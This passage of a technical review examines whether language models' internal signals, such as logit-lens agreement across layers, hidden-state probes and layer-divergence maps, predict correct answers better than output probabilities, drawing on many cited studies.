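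If neuron agreement did predict correctness better than text agreement, the next test would be to feed the same answers to a different model and compute the overlap from that model's neurons. Equally good results would mean that neurons are a useful way to compare texts, but that those of the model that wrote the answers give no extra information about correctness. Code would be the best place to start, because there is no majority vote to compare against and the *OpenHalDet* results give some reason to expect that internal similarity might help.

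## Does agreement between a model's layers signal a correct answer?

When the answer is a single token, such as "True" or "B", a model is somewhat more likely to be right if its layers settle early on that answer. But one study of long chains of reasoning finds that right answers contain a larger share of tokens on which the layers settle late. Both findings may be true, because they come from different measurements.

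### The logit lens

Most of this work uses the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final steps (rescaling, the unembedding matrix *W* and the softmax) to the hidden state **h**_ℓ after every layer ℓ:

*p*_ℓ = softmax(*W* · Norm(**h**_ℓ))

This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Balogh gives examples from the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. After "Abraham", the top prediction is "Lincoln" from the first layer on. In a harder case, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the second-to-last layer.

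The logit lens has known distortions. The unembedding matrix fits the format of the last hidden state, and earlier hidden states may hold the same information in another format. The tuned lens, a 2023 refinement, fits a small correction for each layer. Balogh measured how often each lens's top prediction was the actual next token, using 204,800 tokens. At the fourth layer, the logit lens was right 5.0% of the time and the tuned lens 11.7%. At the last layer, both scored 39.0%. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes that the logit lens's top predictions in early layers are hard to trust. So an apparent disagreement between an early layer and the last one may be an error introduced by the lens.

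The lens can also be biased towards one answer. Xie and colleagues found that the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% on a set of logic puzzles, whatever the question. They corrected for this by balancing the predictions at each layer. Without this correction, "True" answers would show more agreement between layers than "False" ones, whether or not they were correct.

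Even an accurate lens reading shows only what information is present at a layer, not which information the model uses or what it will say (*PatchLens*, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise calls the method correlational rather than causal.

### Three ways to measure settling

Xie and colleagues' internal consistency is the fraction of a model's intermediate layers (all but the last) whose top prediction matches the final one. Other studies record a depth instead. Prediction depth is the layer from which the top prediction stays the same to the end. Settling depth is the first layer at which the prediction is close to the final one, even if it changes again afterwards. The table applies all three measures to invented predictions from an eight-layer model that answers "True" each time, and treats predictions as close whenever the top answer matches.

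| Answer | Layers 1 to 8 | Internal consistency | Prediction depth | Settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F T T F T T T T | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5 | 2 |
| B | F F F F F F T T | 1/7 = 0.14 | 7 | 7 |
| C | T T T T T T F T | 6/7 = 0.86 | 8 | 1 |

Answer C has the highest internal consistency. By prediction depth it settles last of the three, and by settling depth it settles first.

The choice of measure matters in real models too. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) estimates how much of its depth the model Minimax-M2 uses on three kinds of agent task. A measure based on the similarity of hidden states gives 26% to 47%, depending on the task, while measures based on the logit lens give 89% to 100%.

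### One-token answers

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested internal consistency on two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8×7B, all of which are now old models. They put four sets of questions covering reading comprehension, coin flips and logic into true/false form. Chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer typically had lower internal consistency. On one logic puzzle, a correct chain from Mistral-7B scored 0.88, and a chain with a false step scored 0.66.

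They then sampled 40 answers per question and weighted each answer's vote by its internal consistency. Averaged over the four models and two prompt styles, this weighting gained 0.9 percentage points over a plain majority vote. Weighting by output confidence, measured as the probability gap between the top two answers, gained 0.6 points. The paper reports improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points, but these figures match the gains over greedy decoding with chain-of-thought prompts, and much of that gain comes from voting itself.

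Some layers are more informative than others. When Xie and colleagues fitted a weight for each layer on 500 held-out examples per dataset, the gain over the plain vote rose to 2.2 points. Weights fitted on one logic dataset worked almost as well on the other three datasets.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more accurate but lowered their internal consistency. Low consistency is therefore a sign of a wrong answer only when compared with other answers to the same kind of prompt.

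Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, ran a broader test with prediction depth. They used the tuned lens on five models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, with multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets, some in several versions. The models tended to settle on wrong answers in later layers than correct ones. Of the 85 correlations they list between prediction depth and error, 81 are positive, but only 27 exceed 0.3 and the highest is 0.48. If half the answers are wrong and depths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67.

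Kim and colleagues emphasise that the probability of the final answer jumps at about the same layers whether the answer is right or wrong, and they conclude that simple methods of this kind may not be enough to detect uncertainty. The difference in depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where a model was more accurate, but this trend was statistically significant for only two of the five models.

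Agreement within layers shows a similar pattern. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) examines attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step, in a 28-layer reasoning model. When the model answers correctly, the right option takes the lead about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and 22 of 28 heads favour it about four-fifths of the way through. The main sign of an error is low agreement among the heads in late layers.

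### Comparing every pair of layers

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare all the layers with each other, without the logit lens. They take the hidden state after each layer at a relevant token, such as the answer, and apply the softmax to its coordinates. This turns the hidden state into a list of positive numbers that sum to 1, though the numbers aren't probabilities of anything in particular. For each ordered pair of layers, they then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

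*S*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *p*ᵢ(*k*) ln(*p*ᵢ(*k*) / *p*ⱼ(*k*))

The KL divergence between two layers' lists of probabilities is zero when the lists match, and it depends on the order in which they are compared. For the lists (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. Comparing every pair of layers in both directions, and each layer with itself, gives a map of 1,024 such numbers from a single pass through a 32-layer model. A set of decision trees, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, uses the map to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

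Badash and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B on tasks that include factual questions, school mathematics, film reviews and pronoun puzzles. They compared the maps with linear probes on hidden states, using AUPRC and the Brier loss. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a score identifies wrong answers. A random score's expected AUPRC is the share of wrong answers, not 0.5. The Brier loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They report 1 minus this loss, so higher is better for both measures. The table shows the maps' lead over the probes in percentage points.

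| Model | Same task, AUPRC | Same task, Brier | New task, AUPRC | New task, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.8 | +4.9 | +2.9 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.4 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.7 | +3.4 | +1.4 | +4.3 |

On the task used for training, the maps rank errors almost as well as probes do, and for Llama-3.1-8B they use a quarter as many input numbers. On a new task, they rank errors slightly better than probes do.

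Badash and colleagues also trained both methods on Qwen3-14B at full precision and tested them on a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. The maps had a mean AUPRC of 0.820 over five datasets, compared with 0.800 for the probes. Most of the difference came from mathematics and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The probes did slightly better on two of the other three datasets.

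In this test, the maps have a Brier score of 0.370 and the probes 0.317, where higher is better. Both are far worse than always predicting a 50% chance of being right, which has a loss of 0.25, or a score of 0.75 on the same scale. If the table in fact lists losses, the probes are better calibrated than the maps, but both are still worse than the constant guess. The maps may carry over well to the compressed model as a way to rank answers, but these figures don't support using their output as probabilities.

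The method's decision trees learn which divergences between layers are associated with errors, with no built-in assumption that agreement is good. These divergences differ between models. In Mistral-7B, the most useful comparisons were between nearby layers, while in Qwen3-14B, comparisons between distant layers were useful too. The results show that relations between layers contain information about correctness, but not that layers agree more when the answer is right.

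### Predicting correctness from layer-by-layer logits

Other researchers train classifiers on the logit lens's output at each layer. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) recorded several features per layer, including the entropy of the predictions and the rank and log-probability of the token the model went on to generate. They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict whether the answer was right. Across six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU.

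With the tuned lens, the AUROC of these predictions was slightly lower in all six comparisons, by up to 0.03. Unlike a plain count of agreeing layers, a trained classifier can learn to correct for a distortion that is the same for every answer.

In every model, features from all the layers before the last gave a higher AUROC than features from the last layer alone, but those layers also supply many times more features. The most important single features were the entropy and log-probability at the last layer. The intermediate layers seem to supplement the information in the final prediction.

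Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, reduced each layer to six numbers, the raw scores for "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". They trained classifiers to judge whether statements were true and tested each one on a subject it hadn't seen in training. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 90.7% using the six scores from each layer, 90.5% using a probe on the full hidden state, and 90.0% for the model's own one-word verdicts. The gain was much larger for a model with 1 billion parameters, from 50.8% to 73.9%.

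Lee and Yoshinaga also found that the scores for "True" and "False" stayed closer together across the layers when the model's verdict was wrong. This agrees with the studies of one-token answers. They also found a bias toward affirmative words, which tended to rise earlier than negative ones whether or not the statement was true.

Researchers have applied related scores to other tasks. *MICE for CATs* (2025) estimates whether a model's call to an outside tool is correct. It decodes a draft of the call from each layer, measures each draft's similarity to the final version, and gives these similarities to a classifier along with the model's output confidence. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) looks for ambiguous and unanswerable questions. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) adapts this approach to individual answers by summing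 across layers how much more predictable an answer becomes when the model sees the question.

### Late revision in long reasoning

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), from the University of Virginia and Google, argue in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* that a token whose prediction keeps changing until the last layers has received more effort. They treat this late settling as a good sign.

A token settles at the first layer where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that layer's logit-lens prediction and the final prediction is 0.5 or less. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A deep-thinking token is one that settles in roughly the last 15% of the model, which means layer 31 or later out of 36. An answer's deep-thinking ratio is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

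They drew 25 answers per question from DeepSeek-R1-70B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and two GPT-OSS models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort. The questions came from AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition), and GPQA. For each model setting and set of questions, they sorted the answers into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy. The mean correlation was 0.69, and 30 of the 32 were positive.

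Two simpler measures correlated with accuracy almost as strongly as the ratio did. Self-certainty, a measure of output confidence, had a mean correlation of 0.61, and brevity had 0.59. Each correlation was positive in 29 of 32 settings. A correlation over five bin averages doesn't show how much accuracy changes with the ratio. If accuracy rose across the bins from 70.0% to 70.4% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, the correlation would be nearly perfect, but the ratio would be almost useless for choosing an answer.

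The voting experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues generated the first 50 tokens of 48 answers, kept the half with the highest ratios, finished those and took a majority vote. Across two models and four question sets, this vote matched or beat a vote over all 48 answers in all eight comparisons, with a mean gain of 1.5 points. It also beat a vote over the shortest half in seven comparisons and tied in the other, so the ratio doesn't just measure length.

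The method used about half as many tokens as the full vote, but any rule that drops half the answers after 50 tokens would save about as many. The paper does not compare the method with keeping a random half. It also gives two accuracies for the full vote with GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another. This 2.7-point gap is larger than the method's 2.0-point gain over the higher figure.

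The sign of the correlation depends on which divergence the researchers use. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.87 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 using the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical instability in the KL divergence. Raising the same model's reasoning effort made it more accurate but lowered its deep-thinking ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at higher effort, and that ratios may not be comparable between models or settings.

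Using the share of deep-thinking tokens rather than their count also matters. On one AIME problem, 19.0% of the 3,725 tokens in a correct answer were deep-thinking tokens, compared with 13.9% of the 27,724 tokens in an incorrect one. That is about 700 deep-thinking tokens in the correct answer and 3,900 in the incorrect one. If each of these tokens represents effort, the incorrect answer took more than five times as much effort as the correct one.

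### Do the findings conflict?

The next table shows what late settling is associated with in each comparison. It includes *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), which records the layer at which the prediction's entropy drops below a threshold.

| Study | Where it measures settling | What it compares | Late settling goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Answer token | Answers to true/false questions | Wrong answers |
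| Kim and colleagues | Answer token | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Wrong answers |
| Chen and colleagues | All tokens | Long answers from one model setting | Right answers |
| Chen and colleagues | All tokens | One model at different effort levels | Lower accuracy |
| *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* | All tokens | Different models on mathematics | Stronger models |

The first three rows are compatible, because a model can settle late on many tokens of its reasoning and early on the final answer. Depth also depends strongly on the kind of token. In an example from Chen and colleagues, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after "+" or "=" settled late. The result "13" settled earlier when it appeared again. An answer that consists mostly of new calculation would therefore have a higher deep-thinking ratio than one that repeats itself or doesn't address the problem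 directly.

This could explain both signs. A token that settles late would be one that is hard to predict. In the reasoning, such tokens are often the steps that advance the solution, and a concise, correct solution contains a high proportion of them. By the answer token, the reasoning should already have determined the result, so if the layers are still revising their prediction, that suggests it hasn't.

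Late layers can also suppress a correct answer that was present in earlier ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where this happens on character-counting questions. Xie and colleagues likewise found that probes extracted the right answer more accurately from some middle layers than from later ones.

None of these studies measures both effects on the same answers. A direct test would take right and wrong answers to the same problem and record settling depth separately for the final answer and the reasoning. It would compare only reasoning tokens of the same kind, such as numbers that appear for the first time after an equals sign. If right answers still had more late-settling tokens, that would support the idea that late revision reflects useful work. If the difference disappeared, the deep-thinking ratio would mainly measure how much of an answer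 is calculation.

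## Do internal signals tell more than the model's output probabilities?

Internal signals usually predict correctness a little better than output probabilities, but most of the information a probe finds in the hidden states is also in the output. Studies that report a large gap tend to compare a trained probe with a weak output score. Chen and colleagues at Fudan didn't compare neuron agreement with output confidence, so the evidence comes mainly from studies of hidden states.

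### Scores computed from the output

The simplest output score is log-probability. If the model gave the tokens of an answer the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, the cumulative log-probability is the sum of their logarithms, and the mean log-probability is that sum divided by the number of tokens. The two can rank answers differently because every extra token lowers the sum. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.90 each have a sum of −1.05 and a mean of −0.105, while twenty tokens with a probability of 0.94 each have a sum of −1.24 and a mean of −0.062, so the first answer ranks higher by sum and the second ranks higher by mean.

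Entropy uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the chosen one:

*H* = −Σₖ *p*(*k*) ln *p*(*k*)

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Self-certainty, the score Kang et al. use for best-of-N selection, is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's prediction. In a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33 and a self-certainty of 0.51, while an even split gives an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of zero. Both scores are usually averaged over the answer. In a real vocabulary, self-certainty depends heavily on how small the probabilities of the many unlikely tokens are, but these probabilities hardly affect entropy. DeepConf, a 2025 method, uses confidence scores from token probabilities to filter out weak chains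 of reasoning.

A researcher can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "True". This score, P(True), is easy to compute incorrectly. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines how a widely available software library computes it, using 500 trivia questions. The Qwen3 models often wrote an option label at the position where the library looked for "True", so the score ranked answers no better than chance, with a prediction rejection ratio of −0.013 (0 is random and 1 is perfect). Reading the probability at a different position raised the ratio to 0.756. A probe would have looked far better than P(True) if it had been compared with the library's original score.

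A model can also state its confidence as a number. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report that stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two model families on 100 trivia questions, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are very imprecise. Rewording the request without changing its meaning also moved 4% to 9% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

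### Calibration and post-training

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token of existing text, which rewards accurate probabilities. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that pre-trained models' probabilities for their answers are often well calibrated. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, mostly rewards answers that people or automatic checkers accept. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated on a set of exam questions before post-training and clearly worse afterwards, but this result covers only one model, which is now very old.

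A model's output probabilities can be bad even before post-training. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave yes-or-no logic questions to two Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES to nearly everything, while the one with 4 billion had no such bias and scored 91.4%. The bias therefore seems to come from the smaller model's size. Post-training may have made it worse, but comparing results from before and after can't establish this because the two versions of a model work best with different prompt formats.

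### Turning agreement into a probability

The size of a neuron-agreement score depends on choices unrelated to correctness, such as the neuron threshold, so the score is not a probability. Global Medoid's score also grows with the number of samples. If each pair of answers has a Jaccard index of 0.3, an answer's total score is about 3.1 in a batch of eight and 19.9 in a batch of 64.

Labelled data could turn the score into a probability. A researcher would compute each answer's mean overlap *s* with the other answers to its question, check the answers against a key, and fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, in

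P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

This is called Platt scaling. Suppose the fit gives *a* = 20 and *b* = −6. An overlap of 0.25 then means a 27% chance of being correct, 0.30 means 50%, and 0.35 means 73%. If the data don't follow this curve, the researcher can instead group answers with similar overlaps and use the share of correct answers in each group as the estimate.

If *a* is positive, the conversion doesn't change the ranking, so it would help only in deciding whether to trust the selected answer. The researcher would have to test the fit on new questions, not just new answers to the same questions. The 60 AIME problems in the NAD experiments are too few for that.

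The fit might also fail under a new prompt. Villuri and colleagues had a similar problem with a fitted cut-off between YES and NO. When they reworded the prompt, the old cut-off gave 77% to 83% accuracy if the new wording produced a similar bias, and 63% to 75% if the bias was very different.

### More knowledge inside than outside?

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines what it would mean for a model to know more than it expresses. For each question, it measures knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which a score ranks the right answer higher. A model has "hidden knowledge" if a score that uses its internal values ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities.

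The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. The internal score came from a linear probe, trained on questions about other people and things so that it couldn't simply learn the facts. The output scores were the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

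The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any output score for every model and question type. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B, with Mistral-7B at 48%. A smaller test with Qwen3-32B gave 12.5%. P(True) was always the best output score.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. P(True) was 0.980 for both the correct answer "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

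The gains are much smaller when the score is used to choose one answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of answers chosen from the 1,000 samples.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 |
| Answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

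The probe beats answer probability by 1.8, 2.0 and, for Gemma, 0.5 points. Gemma's gain is the smallest even though its knowledge gap is the largest, because ranking most pairs correctly doesn't guarantee the top-ranked answer is right. The table leaves out selection by P(True), the strongest output score in the ranking test.

For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. This is the most striking evidence for hidden knowledge, but best-of-N selection and neuron agreement can't use it because they only compare answers the model has written.

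*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports the idea of a gap between internal signals and outputs on a different kind of question, estimating economic statistics. A linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often gave better estimates than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the comparison used only written answers, so it doesn't show how much of the information a researcher could recover from the output probabilities.

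### Choosing answers by their hidden states

Two methods use hidden states to choose among sampled solutions to mathematics problems. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, record the hidden states at the start and end of the model's reasoning and subtract one from the other at every layer. They average these differences over 10,000 right answers from past problems, which gives one reference vector **v**_ℓ per layer. A new answer with differences **d**_ℓ gets the score

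(1/*L*) Σ_ℓ ‖**d**_ℓ − **v**_ℓ‖

where *L* is the number of layers. The score is the average distance from a typical right answer, so lower is better. Another 10,000 wrong answers supply a second set of reference vectors for judging whether a single answer is right.

The next table shows each method's percentage accuracy when ranking or voting on 64 answers. "CLUE, first" takes the top-ranked answer, and "CLUE, vote" takes a majority vote among the top 16.

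| Model | Questions | Random | Majority vote | DeepConf | CLUE, first | CLUE, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| | GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| | GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
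| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| | GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

CLUE's vote beat the ordinary vote by an average of 3.8 points and DeepConf by 5.0. Much of this lead comes from Nemotron-1.5B, where CLUE's vote solved four more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than either alternative. With DeepSeek-8B, CLUE and DeepConf tied on both years of AIME and differed by half a point on GPQA. DeepConf did worse than a random answer in three of the nine comparisons, all with the two smaller models. Output confidence therefore looks unreliable in small models and about as good as hidden states in the largest model tested.

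CLUE also uses labelled answers, while DeepConf and the majority vote do not. A fairer baseline would train on output scores from the same answers.

When judging single answers from Polaris-4B on AIME 2024, CLUE was only slightly more accurate than calling every answer correct would have been (81.1% versus 79.2%). GPT-4o scored 64.3% on the same task when it read the full reasoning. CLUE's advantage over always guessing was much larger for Nemotron-1.5B, where it scored 80.9% and calling every answer wrong would have scored 55.0%.

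Liang and colleagues also fed one model's answers into another model and ranked them by the second model's hidden states. Ranking DeepSeek-7B's answers by Nemotron-1.5B's hidden states gave 80.0% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 76.7% for a plain vote. Ranking them by DeepSeek-7B's own hidden states gave little or no improvement over the vote. The gain from using Nemotron-1.5B is one problem in 30, but it suggests that at least some of the signal comes from reading the text, which another model can do just as well.

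The second method, from *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), trains a transformer with about 2 million parameters to score right answers above wrong ones to the same problem. The transformer reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. With three Llama models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using it to choose from eight answers was 3.1 to 8.1 points more accurate than using a 55-million-parameter model that reads only the text.

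Simple scores close most of that gap. For four Qwen3 models and four sets of problems, Li and Zhu compared HSRM with the best of several scores that need no training, including log-probability, entropy and answer length. HSRM was ahead in 12 of the 16 cases, tied in two and behind in two. Its lead ranged from −1.6 to +2.4 points and averaged 0.6:

| Problems | HSRM's mean lead | Range over four models |
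|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.0 | +0.4 to +2.4 |
| MATH-500 | +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.9 |
| AIME | 0.0 | −1.6 to +1.7 |
| OlympiadBench | +1.2 | +0.6 to +1.6 |

This comparison favours the simple scores, since Li and Zhu picked the best one for each case after seeing the results. Cumulative log-probability was best in seven cases, other measures of output confidence in five, and brevity or few steps in four. A user who had to choose one score in advance would do worse, so HSRM's practical advantage is probably larger than 0.6 points. But HSRM needs labelled answers from the same model, and Li and Zhu do not compare it with a majority vote.

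### The model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues looked for where information about correctness disappears between a model's hidden states and its answer. They gave the model a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Each of the 600 sets of premises appeared twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single edit. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

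A linear probe on the same model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the set and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Taken alone, this comparison suggests that the hidden states contain a great deal of information that the model's output doesn't reflect.

But the output contains most of this information too. The margin is the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO, and the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Ranking the conclusions by margin, which requires no training, gave an AUROC of 0.887. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was positive, so the model answered YES to all of them. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

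Four invented margins show how this happens, and how to repair it:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin − 2.93 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | +0.67 | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | YES | +0.27 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.7 | YES | −0.23 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.4 | YES | −0.53 | NO |

The ranking is perfect, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Subtracting 2.93, the value that Villuri and colleagues fitted on labelled examples, corrects all the answers here. On the real questions, where the ranking is imperfect, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. A researcher who knows that half the conclusions are valid can use the median margin as the cut-off instead, which requires no labelled examples and gave the same 81.0%.

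Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, but the margins ranked the conclusions about as well as before. The examples seem to have corrected the model's bias towards YES rather than taught it logic. When the model could reason at length before answering, accuracy reached 90.2%, so reasoning did more than move the cut-off.

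The probe's advantage shrinks in larger models:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin also avoids this problem.

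Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output. This conclusion somewhat understates the probe's advantage for the smallest model. The probe's lead in AUROC was only 0.076, but its accuracy was 89.8%, nearly nine points above that of the repaired output. For the 4B model, the probe's accuracy was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%. The probe was right about 52 of the 82 questions the model got wrong, so, given the two accuracies, it was wrong about roughly 30 that the model got right.

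Some of the probe's success doesn't involve logic. A probe on hidden states from the conclusion without the premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because some invalid conclusions sound implausible. To remove this clue, Villuri and colleagues asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than the one for logic, so the output sometimes lacks a meaningful part of what the probe can find. With four to six moves, neither score was much better than chance.

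They also tested the more common case, where the model writes its own conclusion. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a probe on the hidden states did. For the 4B model under strict marking, the AUROC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the probe. Many wrong answers were only fragments. A probe can therefore seem to detect hidden knowledge when it is only picking up features visible in the text.

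However, the one-number repair can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because it doesn't change the order of the answers and their measure depends only on that order. The gap must come from differences in ranking, which could reflect hidden knowledge or the weakness of the output scores they chose.

### What hidden states add to a good output score

A stricter test is to give a classifier the output scores, then measure how much adding the hidden states improves it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) runs this test on a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the output scores alone were already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically significant.

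In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removes an average of 60.3% of a probe's signal across 14 models. The remaining signal depends on the model's architecture and training, and Carmichael found no way to recover it from the output. These results suggest that hidden states add a modest amount of information beyond the output probabilities.

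Another method produced much larger gains, but it was compared with a weaker output score. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 multiple-choice questions and, for each one, subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong options from the hidden state for the right option. They averaged these differences to get a single direction. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state pointed furthest in that direction.

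The baseline method chose the option whose text had the highest log-probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the direction scored 44.7% against the baseline's 35.0% with Llama-3.2-1B, 61.1% against 41.0% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and 66.5% against 44.4% with Gemma-2-2B. Across five models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gains over the baseline reached 32.0 points on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gains were between 38.1 and 51.8 points.

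The log-probability of an option's text is a poor measure of which option a model favours. It depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right, and in this set-up the options never appeared together in the model's input. The usual alternative is to list the options as A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities of the letters.

Armstrong and colleagues use log-probability as their main comparison throughout. Their gains may therefore come partly from log-probability being a weak baseline, not only from information missing from the output.

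The gains may be largest on TruthfulQA because its wrong answers are things people often write, so a model trained to predict text may give them a high probability. The direction has the advantage of being derived from 50 labelled examples, but it could reflect either truth or the typical style of the right answers.

Letters aren't a perfect readout either. When Villuri and colleagues asked the 4B model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but with the letters reversed. A researcher who tried only that format would have greatly underestimated how well the output distinguishes valid conclusions from invalid ones.

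### What trained confidence tracks

If hidden states contain extra information about correctness, training a model to predict its own accuracy should bring it out. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried this with ten open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out their reasoning. Yax and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They trained a linear probe, together with small adjustments to the model's weights, to predict this accuracy before the model answered.

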